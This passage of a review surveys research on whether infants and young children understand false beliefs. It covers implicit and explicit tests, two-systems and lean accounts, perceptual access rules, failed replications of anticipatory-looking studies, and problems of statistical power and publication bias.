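The first is that people have one ability to represent beliefs from infancy onwards, and explicit tests hide it. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) defend this view. An infant who is only watching Sally has to represent her belief, but does not have to choose an answer or hold back what they know about the marble. In *Developmental parallels in understanding minds and bodies*, Leslie (2005) saw Onishi and Baillargeon's result, if correct, as dramatic support for the specialised mechanism he had long proposed.

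Ted Ruffman and Perner argued that if three-year-olds fail because they cannot ignore where the toy really is, 15-month-olds should have the same trouble, since their self-control is worse and the toy was still in one of the boxes. Southgate and colleagues suggested that the question causes the three-year-olds' trouble. A young child who hears "where" may start thinking about the object's location before working out that the question is about a person. That would also explain why the youngest children in the mouse story looked in the wrong place, since the experimenter's prompt also contained "where".

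But Wang and Leslie (2016), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?*, argue that people's eye movements show the same bias towards their own belief. They consider this shared bias evidence that both kinds of test draw on a single ability. It also makes it harder to argue that infants succeed because implicit tests avoid the bias.

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have two systems for reasoning about other minds. One is fast, needs little effort and is already present in infants. It tracks where a person last encountered an object, which Apperly and Butterfill call registration, and this is enough to predict that Sally will go to the basket. The other system represents beliefs as such. It is slower and more flexible, and it develops in the preschool years along with language and self-control. On this account, three-year-olds can look in the right place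 using the fast system, while their spoken answers depend on the slower one, which is still developing.

The third explanation is that children acquire the concept of belief at around four, and infants pass false-belief tests for some other reason. They may have learned rules about how people behave, or they may be responding to what is new in a scene. In a handbook chapter on implicit theory of mind, Rakoczy describes the traditional version of this view, in which young children do not yet understand that people can see the same thing in different ways.

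### Can the fast system's limits give it away?

Unlike the other accounts, the two-systems account predicts that the fast system will fail whenever a person is mistaken about *what* an object is, because on this account the system records only which object the person encountered and where. Apperly and Butterfill call such a failure a signature limit. It should appear at every age, because adults still have the fast system.

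Jason Low and Joseph Watts tested this in 2013 with an object that was blue on one side and red on the other. Participants knew there was one object, but a man who saw each side at a different time should have thought there were two. The study tested whether participants could anticipate which box he would go to, given that he liked blue things. When the man was wrong only about an object's location, three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults all looked in the right place. When he was wrong about how many objects there were, all three groups tended to look in the wrong place, even though the adults could say where he would go.

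The two-systems account predicts this, but the story with the two-coloured object is also more complicated, and people might need longer to work it out. Oktay-Gür, Schulz and Rakoczy gave children aged three to six explicit questions about both kinds of mistake, in closely matched stories, and the children found both equally difficult. Two-year-olds given similar situations in an implicit, interactive form succeeded only when the mistake was about location. If mistakes about identity were simply harder to follow, the older children should have done worse on them too.

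The main evidence against signature limits comes from Scott and Baillargeon (2009), who tested 18-month-olds with two toy penguins, only one of which comes apart into two pieces. The actor always finds the two-piece penguin in pieces and hides a key in it. Then, while she is away, someone puts it together and places it under a transparent cover, with the other penguin under an opaque cover. When she returns with her key, she should mistake the visible penguin for the one that does not open, and so reach for the opaque cover. Infants looked longer when she reached for the transparent cover instead.

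A defender of two systems could reply that infants need not think about the identity of a particular penguin. They need only expect the actor to search for a two-piece penguin somewhere other than where she can see a whole one. This is possible, but each ability added to the fast system makes its limits harder to test. Unless its defenders say in advance which mistaken beliefs it can handle, they can explain either success or failure.

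### Does early success predict later success?

If infants and five-year-olds use the same ability, infants who do well on implicit tests should tend to do well on explicit ones later. The two-systems and conceptual-change views give less reason to expect this.

*Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction* (Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues, 2022) reviews the earlier findings. In one longitudinal study, implicit performance at 18 months was related to explicit performance at 48 months, and a later report from the same study found that it was also related to explicit performance at 50, 60 and 70 months. These results are not independent confirmations because they come from a single project. In 2020, Poulin-Dubois and her colleagues found no such relation between tests in infancy and tests at four to five years.

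Kaltefleiter and colleagues tested 185 children at up to three ages: 27, 36 and 52 months. The children watched cartoons in which an animal looks for a mouse that has moved from one box to another and then left. In half of the false-belief trials, the animal missed only the mouse's departure, and in the other half it missed the move as well. At 27 months, children scored 60% on trials where the animal had seen the move and 42% on trials where it had not, and at 52 months they scored 55% and 45%. The average across both kinds of trial was about 50% at every age, which is what guessing would give.

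Children who did better on the trials where the animal saw the move also did somewhat better on explicit tests. The correlation was 0.29 at 52 months and 0.18 at 36 months, but the correlation at 36 months was not statistically significant. For the other false-belief trials, the correlation was close to zero. Children took both kinds of test at the same age, so these results don't show that one predicts the other over time.

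There are also reasons not to rely much on these correlations. The explicit test at 36 months was a version of the story about Emma's apple, and a child who habitually chose the object's last location would pass both that test and the easier cartoons. This habit does not help on the tests at 52 months, so the correlation of 0.29 is more interesting. But it is one of six correlations that Kaltefleiter and colleagues calculated between looking and explicit tests. If there were no real relationships and the six significance tests were independent, at least one correlation would look significant about a quarter of the time.

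A weak correlation does not show that the abilities are separate either, because an unreliable test cannot correlate strongly with anything. Psychologists estimate the effect as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between children. If it is 0.8 for an explicit test and only 0.2 for a single look, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.2. A study of 57 children, the sample size behind the 0.29, would usually fail to detect a correlation that small.

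Li, Meinhardt and Sodian (2025), in *Neural correlates of false belief understanding in 33- to 36-month-old infants*, looked for a link in brain activity instead. Forty-five children saw where a ball was and then heard where a character called Leo thought it was. One electrical signal over the back of the head differed between true and false beliefs only in children who had passed the Emma's-apple test. Another, nearer the front, differed whether or not they had passed. The signal at the back may reflect an understanding that also helps children answer correctly. But when Leo's belief was false, the sentence they heard named a place where they could see there was no ball, so either signal might partly reflect a mismatch between words and picture.

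### Do infants remember what other people saw?

A more recent proposal doesn't require infants to manage two conflicting views of the same scene. Manea, Kampis and colleagues (2023), in *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory*, tested the idea that young infants remember events better if somebody else was watching too. An infant with this bias would see a ball move while an actor is away but still remember it where the actor saw it. The infant could then correctly predict where the actor will search, without knowing that the actor's belief is false or even that it differs from the infant's own.

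Manea and colleagues showed infants a ball going behind one screen and then another, with an actor watching only the first move. They then lowered one screen to show that nothing was behind it. Eight-month-olds, but not twelve-month-olds, looked longer when the empty place was where the actor had seen the ball go, as if they had expected to find the ball there.

*Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar error, found by measuring infants' pupils, which widen with surprise or mental effort. The study tested 97 infants aged about nine months and 79 aged about 18 months. When the actor had missed an object's move, the younger infants' pupils widened by 1.5% on average if the object reappeared from its real location and by 0.1% if it reappeared from the old one. The 18-month-olds showed the opposite pattern for part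 of the recording, which suggests they remembered where the object was.

Tebbe and colleagues also found that the memory error did not help infants predict what the actor would do. Neither age group expected her to act on her false belief, and the 18-month-olds looked towards the object's real location whether or not she had seen it move. A bias that disappears by 12 or 18 months also cannot easily explain success at 18 or 25 months, though it might explain why Kovács and colleagues' seven-month-olds expected to see the ball.

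Other people's views may still influence infants after the first year, though more weakly. In *Seeing the World From Others' Perspective* (Kampis and Kovács, 2021), 14-month-olds searched a box for objects longer if another person had reason to think something was still inside.

### When a look and an answer disagree

When a three-year-old looks where the mouse left his cheese but names the place where it really is, the child passes one test of belief understanding and fails another. The child may understand the mouse's belief but find the question too demanding. Another possibility is that the child doesn't understand the belief and looks there without thinking about it. Or the two tests may measure different abilities, as Apperly and Butterfill think. The mismatch between the look and the answer fits all three explanations equally well.

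In the earlier formula, removing the question may raise *g* (the chance of passing without using the ability) as well as *s* (the chance of coping with the test), so the implicit test is not necessarily more trustworthy for being easier. The explicit test is not necessarily more trustworthy either, because a child can misunderstand a question, even though a spoken answer seems more deliberate.

Testing more children would measure the gap more precisely but would not explain it. To choose between the explanations, researchers need a case where each predicts a different result, such as the two-coloured object, or a version of the looking test that a child could not pass by following a simpler rule.

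## What is the simplest explanation of a child's success?

Rich explanations of a child's success credit the child with representing beliefs. Lean explanations propose that the child follows a simpler rule, or does something simpler still, such as responding to novelty. Researchers have to work out what the simpler rule might be before they can build a test that a child could not pass by following it.

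The dispute between the two kinds of explanation began before the infant false-belief studies and has since extended to whether language models rely on shortcuts. In the 1980s and 1990s, psychologists used looking times to argue that infants understand a good deal about physics and number. For example, infants looked longer when a screen seemed to swing back through a solid box. Marshall Haith objected in 1998 that infants may look longer for perceptual reasons, such as novelty, and that researchers were too quick to credit infants with reasoning.

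Researchers who studied chimpanzees had much the same argument. In 2001 Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello reported that low-ranking chimpanzees preferred to go for food when a dominant rival had not seen somebody hide it. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk replied that a chimpanzee can judge what a rival has seen only from where the rival was and which way it faced. It could therefore learn to avoid food that a rival has faced, even if it had no concept of seeing.

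### People search where they last saw something

Perner and Ruffman made a similar reply to Onishi and Baillargeon in 2005. They suggested that infants might use a rule about behaviour, which de Villiers and de Villiers word as "people go to where they last saw something". An infant with this rule expects Sally to go to the basket without considering what she believes. The rule also gives the right answer in the true-belief control, where Sally watches the move and so last saw the marble in the box.

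To separate the rule from belief attribution, researchers need a person whose belief does not come from seeing the object in a particular place. *False belief in infancy* (Heyes, 2014) describes such a case, which Hyun-joo Song and Baillargeon created in 2008 for infants aged fourteen and a half months. An actor repeatedly reached for a doll with blue hair and ignored a toy skunk. The doll then went into a plain box, and the skunk went into a box with a tuft of blue hair attached. If the actor was away at the time, infants looked longer when she reached for the plain box, as if they had expected the hair to mislead her. If she had watched, they looked longer when she reached for the box with the hair.

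The actor who was away never saw the doll in either box, so the rule makes no prediction about her. A defender could add another rule, that people reach for a box if part of what they want is sticking out of it. That rule would explain the result, but only because the defender added it afterwards.

A more general test gives infants private information about what a person can see. In 2011 Atsushi Senju and his co-workers let some 18-month-olds try on an opaque blindfold and others a see-through one that looked the same. The infants then watched an actor wear a blindfold while a puppet removed a toy. Only those who had tried the opaque blindfold looked towards where the actor would wrongly expect the toy to be. A rule about visible behaviour cannot explain the difference, because both groups watched the same behaviour. Kano and colleagues' study of apes used the same idea, with a barrier instead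 of a blindfold.

But the infants may have understood only that the actor could not see. They could still be following the rule about where people last saw something, with "saw" meaning more than facing the right way. This is close to the idea of registration in Apperly and Butterfill's two-systems account, so that account is neither fully rich nor fully lean. *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* (Low, Apperly and colleagues, 2016) sets out the account.

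### Infants may be responding to what is new

Heyes thinks infants may not need any rule about people. On her account, they see the scenes as colours, shapes and movements, and look longer at combinations that differ from what they remember. She adds that a sudden event, such as the actor's reappearance, can disrupt their memory of what came just before it, an effect psychologists call retroactive interference.

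In Onishi and Baillargeon's study, every infant had already seen the actor reach towards the green box three times. A reach towards the yellow box should therefore look new, unless the infant remembers some other movement towards yellow:

| What the infant saw | What the infant remembers, according to Heyes | Reach that should look newer |
|---|---|---|
| The toy stays in the green box | Movements towards green | Yellow |
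| The toy moves to yellow while the actor watches | A recent movement towards yellow | Green |
| The toy moves to yellow while she is away | Movements towards green, because her return disrupts memory of the toy's move | Yellow |
| The toy moves to yellow while she watches, then back while she is away | A recent movement towards yellow, because her return disrupts memory of the move back | Green |

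The last column matches the results in all four scenes, but one step is weak. A single movement towards yellow might make a reach towards yellow less surprising, but it is not obvious why it would make that reach less surprising than a reach towards green, which infants had seen three times.

Distraction could also explain Southgate and colleagues' result. If the ringing phone and the actor's turning head distracted the children, they may have missed what the bear did next. They would then have looked at the window next to where they themselves had last noticed the ball.

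*How fresh a look?* (Scott and Baillargeon, 2014) rejects the claim that low-level processes like these can explain all the infant findings. Heyes proposes testing this by showing infants the same movements without a person. If novelty explains how long infants look, they should look just as they did before. *Do infants understand false beliefs?* (Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar experiment that replaced the actor with a toy crane. Infants showed the same pattern of looking, although adults did not think the crane had beliefs. This fits the novelty account well, but another explanation is that infants might attribute beliefs much more widely than adults do.

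Adults can show a similar effect. They respond more slowly when a cartoon figure sees something different from what they see, and some psychologists took this as evidence that people automatically work out what others see. According to Cognition and Culture's *Is submentalizing part of the genetic tool-kit of human social cognition?*, a 2014 study by Santiesteban and co-workers found the same effect after replacing the figure with an arrow, which can direct attention but cannot see.

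Eighteen-month-olds help a man differently depending on whether he saw somebody move his toy. Novelty does not easily explain this, and belief may not explain it either. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues describe a version by Beate Priewasser and her co-workers in which the man struggled with a third, neutral box, so his false belief about the toy no longer explained what he was doing. The children's helping still differed between the conditions in the same way. They may have been responding to how interested the man seemed in the toy, since he had shown more interest in the false-belief condition.

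### Someone who did not see will get it wrong

The psychologist William Fabricius has proposed a simple explanation for much older children, including those who pass the standard test. He thinks that from about age four they follow two rules. The first is that a person who sees something knows about it, and a person who doesn't see it does not. The second is that a person who knows will act correctly, and a person who doesn't know will act incorrectly. He calls this perceptual access reasoning, and thinks children don't reason about beliefs until about six or seven.

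With two containers, a child who expects Sally to be wrong has to choose the basket, which is the right answer. Other versions of the story separate this child from one who understands what Sally believes:

| Story | Child who attributes beliefs | Child who follows Fabricius's rules |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, two containers | Basket | Basket |
| False belief, with an empty bag as a third container | Basket | Basket or bag |
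| True belief, but Sally leaves after the move and comes back | Box | Basket |
| Sally never saw the marble in either container | No preference | Basket |

Four- and five-year-olds have failed three-container tests in the way Fabricius predicts. But *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* (2020) describes a later study in which children did well with three containers. Its researchers suggested that three separate yes-or-no questions had confused the earlier children, and that a single open question would have been clearer.

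Researchers introduced the true-belief control to check that three-year-olds who fail the false-belief test can follow the story, and most of these children pass it. Surprisingly, as children begin to pass the false-belief test, they begin to fail the control, saying that a character who watched the object move will look in its old place. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) reports that several laboratories have found this pattern, and that children pass the control again only at around age eight to ten.

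Fabricius's rules explain the failures. When Sally comes back, she can't see the marble inside the box, so a child following the rules concludes that she doesn't know where it is and will go to the wrong place. If Fabricius is right, passing the standard test at age four or five is not good evidence that a child understands beliefs, and much of the research on preschoolers needs a new interpretation.

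Nese Oktay-Gür and Hannes Rakoczy think the question itself misleads four-year-olds. Everyone in the room has just watched the object move, so the answer is obvious, and people rarely ask what somebody thinks unless that person might be mistaken. A four-year-old who has started to notice this may suspect a trick and look for a mistake that Sally could have made. Three-year-olds take the question literally and answer correctly.

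The evidence for this is fairly good. Children had no trouble with a nonverbal version of the control, or when the experimenter warned them that it was a "baby question". They also did much better if the control came before the false-belief story. *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks…* (Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues, 2022) reports a comparison in which the control question was just as trivial but was about a sign instead of a person's mind, and the difficulty disappeared.

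Schidelko and Rakoczy then tested the two explanations against each other with 165 children aged four to seven. In the standard control, a cat watches a flower move from one box to another, leaves and returns. Children who had passed a false-belief test correctly predicted where the cat would go only about 20% of the time. In another version, a cow missed the move, and the experimenter asked about both animals. Asking about the cat now made sense because the cow was mistaken, but the cat still left and came back, so a child following Fabricius's rules should say that both animals will go to the old box. Children gave the right answer for both animals more often than the 25% expected from guessing.

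Fabricius replied in 2026 that the older children had raised the average. In his reanalysis, seven-and-a-half-year-olds scored 90% on the question about the cat, while four-and-a-half-year-olds scored 55%, which is consistent with guessing. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (Rakoczy and Schidelko, 2026) answers that Fabricius should have left out children who failed the initial false-belief test, since the puzzle concerns those who pass it. Among children who had passed, every age group scored at least 75%.

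Excluding those children makes sense, but it leaves few four-year-olds. With four versions of the test and four age groups, each version had only about ten children of each age before any exclusions. Rakoczy and Schidelko acknowledge that this analysis was exploratory because they had not planned it clearly enough in advance. They allow for a compromise in which four-year-olds understand belief but sometimes fall back on simpler rules.

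### Do children distinguish ignorance from a false belief?

Someone who never saw where an object went is ignorant of its location but not mistaken about it. A child who understands belief should expect a mistaken person to search in a particular wrong place, but should have no firm expectation about where an ignorant person will search. Barone, Wenzel and colleagues (2022) used this difference to test 81 children with an average age of 40 months in *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?*

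A puppet bear lives in a house with two slides, each leading down to a box. The bear comes down the slide next to the box where she expects to find food, and the child has to catch her with a sieve. In each story, food goes into one box and another puppet then moves it to the other. The bear sees both events, only the first, or neither. The researchers recorded which side the child looked at first and where the child put the sieve:

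| What the bear saw | Looked first at the box with food | Put the sieve by the box with food |
|---|---|---|
| Both events (true belief) | 77% | 79% |
| Only the first (false belief) | 43% | 46% |
| Neither (ignorance) | 51% | 65% |

Children clearly distinguished true from false belief, which would have counted as a success in a study without the ignorance condition. But when the bear had a false belief, their choices were compatible with guessing. Their first looks did not differ reliably between false belief and ignorance, and they hesitated about equally in both. Barone and colleagues conclude that children probably tracked whether the bear knew where the food was, rather than what she believed. In this version of the lean account, children expect a knowledgeable bear to succeed and have no expectation about an ignorant one.

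An average near 50% could also come from a mixture of children who understood belief and children who did not. If so, the children who understood belief should also have passed a standard false-belief test, but Barone and colleagues found no link between performance on the two tasks after accounting for age.

Where children put the sieve is harder to explain. If they saw no difference between a mistaken bear and an ignorant one, they should have done the same for both, but they chose the box with food reliably more often when the bear was ignorant. This preference came from children who failed the standard test. Those who passed chose at random for the ignorant bear, as a child who understands belief should. Under Fabricius's rules, they would have chosen the empty box.

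The ignorance condition may also have confused children, because the bear could perhaps hear what was happening from inside the house and the child had to choose even though there was no right answer. Infants have given clearer results. In the study with two toy penguins, infants looked about equally at either reach when the actor did not know which penguin was where, as we would expect if they distinguish ignorance from false belief.

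### How a button press imitated mind-reading

Sometimes the simpler explanation has nothing to do with how people think about others. Kovács and colleagues found that adults spot a ball faster if a cartoon character has reason to believe it is there, even when the adults do not expect it. Phillips et al. (2015) ran 13 experiments and traced this effect to the timing of a button press.

They first repeated the original experiment three times and found the same effect each time. But when adults expected the ball themselves, they were *slower* if the character expected it too. Belief tracking could not explain why the character's belief seemed to help when adults did not expect the ball and hinder when they did.

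Phillips et al. then asked adults to press the button when the ball was *absent*. If the character's belief mattered, the pattern should have reversed, but it stayed the same. The pattern also appeared when a wall blocked the character's view of the ball.

The cause was the original experiment's attention check, which required adults to press another button when the character left. The character had to leave at different times to acquire different beliefs, so the timing of the check varied with the belief. People respond more slowly when they have just responded to something else, and responses were slowest in the conditions where the check came latest.

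To separate the two explanations, Phillips et al. varied the beliefs and the timing independently. The last column below shows how much the effect of the character's belief depended on the adult's own belief, in milliseconds:

| Version | Do the character's beliefs vary? | Does the timing of the check vary with the condition? | Size of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, three samples | Yes | Yes | 66 to 175 |
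| Wall blocks the character's view | No | Yes | 109 |
| Check moved to a fixed time | Yes | No | 12 (not reliable) |
| A lightbulb replaces the character | No | Yes | 86 |
| Character present, lightbulb comes on at unrelated times | Yes | No | 5 and −33 (neither reliable) |

The pattern appeared whenever the timing varied with the condition, even with no character on the screen, and disappeared when the timing did not vary. This is much stronger evidence that timing mattered than pointing out that it could have.

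*Measuring Mentalizing Ability* (2016), which used a sped-up version of the same films, argues that timing is unlikely to explain all of its own results. Its argument rests partly on correlations between how quickly people made the two responses, which is a weaker check because the timing in its films still varied with the character's belief. Phillips et al. say that their experiments do not rule out automatic belief tracking in adults. The experiments also do not undermine the infant results, since infants were not asked to press buttons.

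### Is one concept simpler than many rules?

Andrew Whiten, who studied apes, argued in the 1990s that belief attribution can be the simpler explanation when there are many situations to explain, although each lean explanation can seem simpler for a single experiment. Suppose a person can form a belief in four ways (seeing, touching, hearing from somebody or working it out) and act on it in four ways (searching, reaching, pointing or answering). A child would need 16 rules to cover every combination separately, but only eight with a concept of belief: four that connect evidence to beliefs and four that connect beliefs to actions.

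But when there is only one kind of evidence and one kind of action, a single rule can link them, while the belief account needs one rule linking evidence to belief and another linking belief to action. Most infant studies involve somebody who sees or fails to see an object move and then reaches for it, so the belief account has less of an advantage in simplicity than the number of studies suggests. Heyes also points out that the belief account assumes infants understand that the actor has really gone and is not just out of view, that she cannot see what happens while she is away, and that she will think the object is where she last saw it.

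Simplicity can also favour a lean account. Fabricius uses one set of rules to explain success on the false-belief test and failure on both the three-container test and the true-belief control. In a response to his critics in Monograph Matters (2022), he notes that they generally blame such failures on tests that were too demanding. They therefore need one concept plus an explanation for each failure.

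This makes the belief account easy to fit to results after the fact. A defender can say that children who pass understand belief and that children who fail were given too hard a test. In the earlier formula, the defender can assume that every child has the ability (*c* = 1) and choose a new value of *s* for each experiment, which fits any score from *g* upwards. A critic can assume that no child has it (*c* = 0) and choose a new *g* each time, which fits any score. Heyes's account has this problem too. In the supporting notes to *False Belief in Infancy*, she says that the actor's return made infants forget the toy's move back to the green box, but they must still have remembered its earlier move to the yellow one.

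Heyes considers the belief and novelty accounts tied. She doubts that simplicity can break the tie, because there are several kinds of simplicity and no agreed way to weigh them. She is right that new experiments are a better way to choose between the accounts, provided that both sides commit to their predictions first.

If both sides agreed beforehand that a crane has no beliefs, and infants then responded to it just as they do to a person, the result would count against the belief account of that test. A different response would count against the novelty account, but not against a rule about how *people* behave. To challenge that rule, researchers could tell a toddler that somebody has lied to Sally about where her marble is. If the toddler expects Sally to act on the lie, without any practice on similar stories, a rule about where she last saw the marble cannot explain it. If a larger,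 preregistered study found that four-year-olds who pass the false-belief test usually fail the question about the cat even with the mistaken cow beside it, Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy's explanation would be much harder to defend.

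## What happened when the infant studies were repeated?

Most of the infant findings rest on small groups of children tested in a single laboratory, often with only one test scene per child. When other laboratories repeated these studies, they often got different results. In 2018, Kulke and Rakoczy examined 65 published and unpublished studies, 36 of which used anticipatory looking. They counted a repeat as successful if it reproduced every main effect of the original and as partly successful if it reproduced only some. According to Zimmer's *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (2025), failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes with every method.

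A count like this gives a tiny repeat the same weight as a large one. It also doesn't show whether the original was wrong or the repeat was badly done, so we have to look at individual studies.

### How much can twenty children show?

Many laboratories have repeated Southgate and colleagues' study of 25-month-olds. An actor looked away while a puppet removed a ball, and 17 of 20 children then looked first at the window where she should have expected to find the ball. The 95% interval, which is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from 62% to 97%.

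The whole interval is above 50%, so these children were probably not guessing. But we can't tell from this sample whether nearly all such children would look at the correct window or only a modest majority would.

The test had two versions, with ten children in each. The version in which the actor missed both the ball's move and its removal is more important, because a child cannot pass it by looking at the ball's last location. Eight of ten children passed this version (interval 44% to 97%). Guessing would produce eight or more correct looks in about one in 18 groups of ten, so this version's result alone could not rule out guessing.

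A sample of 20 needs at least 15 correct looks to differ from guessing at the usual statistical threshold. The chance of getting that many depends on the true success rate:

| True share who look at the correct window | Chance that at least 15 of 20 do |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 80% | 80% |

A study of this size will usually miss a modest effect and exaggerate any it detects. If the true rate of correct looks were 60%, samples with 15 or more correct looks would average about 78%.

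### Repeating the anticipatory-looking study

In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) remade the films and tested only the more important version. Their first experiment, in Salzburg, had 48 children, mostly aged two to three. Like Southgate and colleagues, they analysed only children who had looked at the correct window in the second demonstration, before anyone had a false belief. This left 20 children, and 7 of them looked at the correct window in the test.

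Schuwerk and his co-authors then preregistered a second experiment, fixing the method and analysis in advance. They tested 78 children aged 25 months, mostly in Munich, but excluded 51 who failed the second demonstration and 10 for other reasons. Six of the remaining 17 looked at the correct window. The researchers had wanted to analyse 50 children but stopped early because they would have had to test about 230 to get that many. When they included children who had failed the demonstration, 28 of 58 looked at the correct window, about what guessing would give.

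Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018), in *How (not) to measure infant Theory of Mind*, showed the original films to 24-month-olds in Hamburg. Each child saw both versions, but the comparison closest to the original study uses only the version each child saw first.

The closest repeat involved two of the original researchers, Southgate and Gergely Csibra. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest with the original films, changing only the ringing phone to a bell. They excluded 70 children for inattention, procedural errors or not looking at either side. Only 49 of the other 90 looked at the correct side in the second demonstration, and 22 of those 49 did so in the test. The interval for this result, about 31% to 60%, does not overlap with the original's.

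The table shows how many children looked first at the correct side in each version:

| Study | Actor missed only the removal | Actor missed the move and the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Salzburg | Not tested | 7 of 20 |
| Munich and Salzburg | Not tested | 6 of 17 |
| Hamburg | 10 of 14 | 2 of 16 |
| Copenhagen and Budapest | 15 of 31 | 7 of 18 |

Across the four repeats, 22 of 71 children (31%) passed the more important version, which is worse than guessing. In Hamburg the children seem to have looked at the ball's last location, since most passed the version where that is the correct place to look and failed the other. The Copenhagen and Budapest results look more like guessing in both versions. Schuwerk and colleagues report that Kulke and her co-workers also failed to reproduce the more important version in a large sample of children aged two to six.

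The demonstrations may be a bigger problem than the test. If children don't look in advance to where the actor will reach, even when she has watched somebody hide the ball, their looks can't show what they think she believes. In the original study, 20 of 31 children looked at the correct window in the second demonstration, but at least that many would do so by chance about once in 13 tries. Kampis and colleagues therefore accept that the original study may not have selected children who were predicting the actor's reach.

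They conclude that this result should no longer count as evidence that two-year-olds understand false beliefs. They also say their own result is not evidence that two-year-olds lack this understanding, because the films did not get children to predict even the simplest action.

Some repeat studies were more successful. In the Munich laboratory, 36 of 54 adults looked at the correct window. Wang and Leslie reported success with 19 of 27 children, whose average age was about three, and 28 of 44 adults. But Schuwerk and colleagues point out that Wang and Leslie's results are significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction, and that Wang and Leslie had changed the rules for excluding people. The evidence from adults is also mixed. In *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect*, Kulke, Wübker and Rakoczy (2019) ran two preregistered studies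 of adults with more realistic scenes and could not reproduce earlier results.

Results from Clements and Perner's story about the mouse and his cheese have replicated much more reliably. Several laboratories have found that children between three and five look where the mouse should expect his cheese to be. Schuwerk and colleagues suggest that the story works because the experimenter tells children what the mouse wants, while children who watch the silent films have to infer what the actor wants. These results are good evidence that anticipatory looking can work as a test, but these children are older than the infants whose abilities are in dispute.

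### Helping, fetching and looking longer

The helping task does not depend on eye movements, so the problems with the films cannot explain failures to reproduce its result. In 2017 Poulin-Dubois and Yott tested 18-month-olds on versions of Buttelmann and colleagues' helping task and Onishi and Baillargeon's looking-time task. Dörrenberg and colleagues report that neither reproduced the original result. In 2018 Crivello and Poulin-Dubois reported another failure to reproduce the helping result. Priewasser and her co-workers did find the difference in helping in their study with the third box, though belief may not explain it.

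Dörrenberg and his co-authors also used a game that Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra had developed for 17-month-olds, in which the child fetches a toy. An experimenter puts two unfamiliar toys in two boxes, and somebody else swaps them, either while he is away or while he is watching. He then points to one box and asks the child for the "Sefo" inside. If he missed the swap, he must want the toy now in the other box. If he saw it, he wants the toy in the box he is pointing to.

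Of the Hamburg children, 71% chose the box the man pointed to when he had seen the swap, and 63% did when he had missed it, but the difference was not reliable. Most children may just have followed his pointing. They were older than the children in the original study, although it would be odd for a child to lose the ability to take into account what he had seen by the age of two.

The same 66 children also watched new films in which an actor reached either for the box where he should have thought a ball was or for the other box. A camera recorded how long the children looked and how much their pupils widened. On the first film each child saw, looking times did not reveal any expectation about what the actor with a false belief would do. But the children's pupils widened by an average of 11% when he reached for the other box, compared with 4% when he reached for the box where he should have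 thought the ball was.

When Dörrenberg and his co-authors included the second film as well, both measures showed the predicted difference, but only for children who had seen the unexpected reach first. This partial success needs another repeat, since the pupil measure was new and the researchers had not predicted the order effect.

Other partial successes follow a pattern that Zimmer describes, in which children respond correctly when somebody has a true belief but seem to guess when the belief is false. They may be tracking only whether the person knows something. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) note that this would be enough to pass some implicit tasks.

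Researchers have continued to report positive results with other methods. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, found that toddlers evaluate characters by their intentions even when a false belief about a toy's location prevents a good outcome. This study did not repeat an earlier one, so it does not confirm the original findings, but the failures of other tests are not direct evidence against it.

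### Pooling the studies does not remove their bias

In 2019 Barone, Corradi and Gomila published a meta-analysis of infants' performance on implicit false-belief tests. Pooling many small studies can give a more precise estimate of an effect than any one of them could, but it cannot remove a bias that the studies share.

The main worry is publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals publish successes more readily than failures. Suppose the true success rate is 60%, and laboratories publish only samples of 20 children in which at least 15 succeed. Ten published studies would then include 200 children, with an average success rate of about 78%. The interval around that average would run from roughly 72% to 84%, which would look precise but exclude the true rate.

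Small studies that report larger effects than big ones are a common sign of publication bias. The anticipatory-looking results fit this pattern, since 85% of the 20 children in the original study succeeded, compared with 45% of the 49 in the two-lab repeat. But two studies are too few to show publication bias, and the difference could have other causes.

Journals can solve this better by deciding whether to accept a study without seeing its results. *Royal Society Open Science* did this for Kampis and colleagues, so its decision did not depend on whether their repeat had succeeded.

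### Do the infant tests measure the same ability?

Even if every study had repeated perfectly, the tests might not measure an understanding of belief. An infant who always looks at a ball's last location will produce the same result in every laboratory, but that result isn't evidence that the infant understands belief. Researchers therefore also check the tests for convergent validity, which is whether infants who pass one test tend to pass others meant to measure the same ability.

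The explicit tests for preschoolers correlate with each other, but the implicit tests in Hamburg mostly did not. Among children tested on false beliefs, looking at the correct window in the original films correlated at 0.18 with success in the fetching game. Across both the true-belief and false-belief groups, longer looking at the unexpected reach had almost exactly zero correlation with success in the game.

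The one strong correlation, 0.71, was between looking time and pupil size among the 22 children who saw the unexpected reach first. Both measures came from the same films, so a child who found a film more interesting might have looked longer and had wider pupils without thinking about anyone's belief.

Dörrenberg and colleagues consider the missing correlations a problem for both the view that infants already have the adult concept of belief and the two-systems account, because on either view the implicit tests should all draw on the same ability. In earlier work, Yott and Poulin-Dubois also found no systematic pattern of correlations between infant tests.

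There are two reasons to be careful about this argument. Only 24 children contributed to the correlation of 0.18, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. A test consisting of one look is also probably unreliable, which weakens any correlation.

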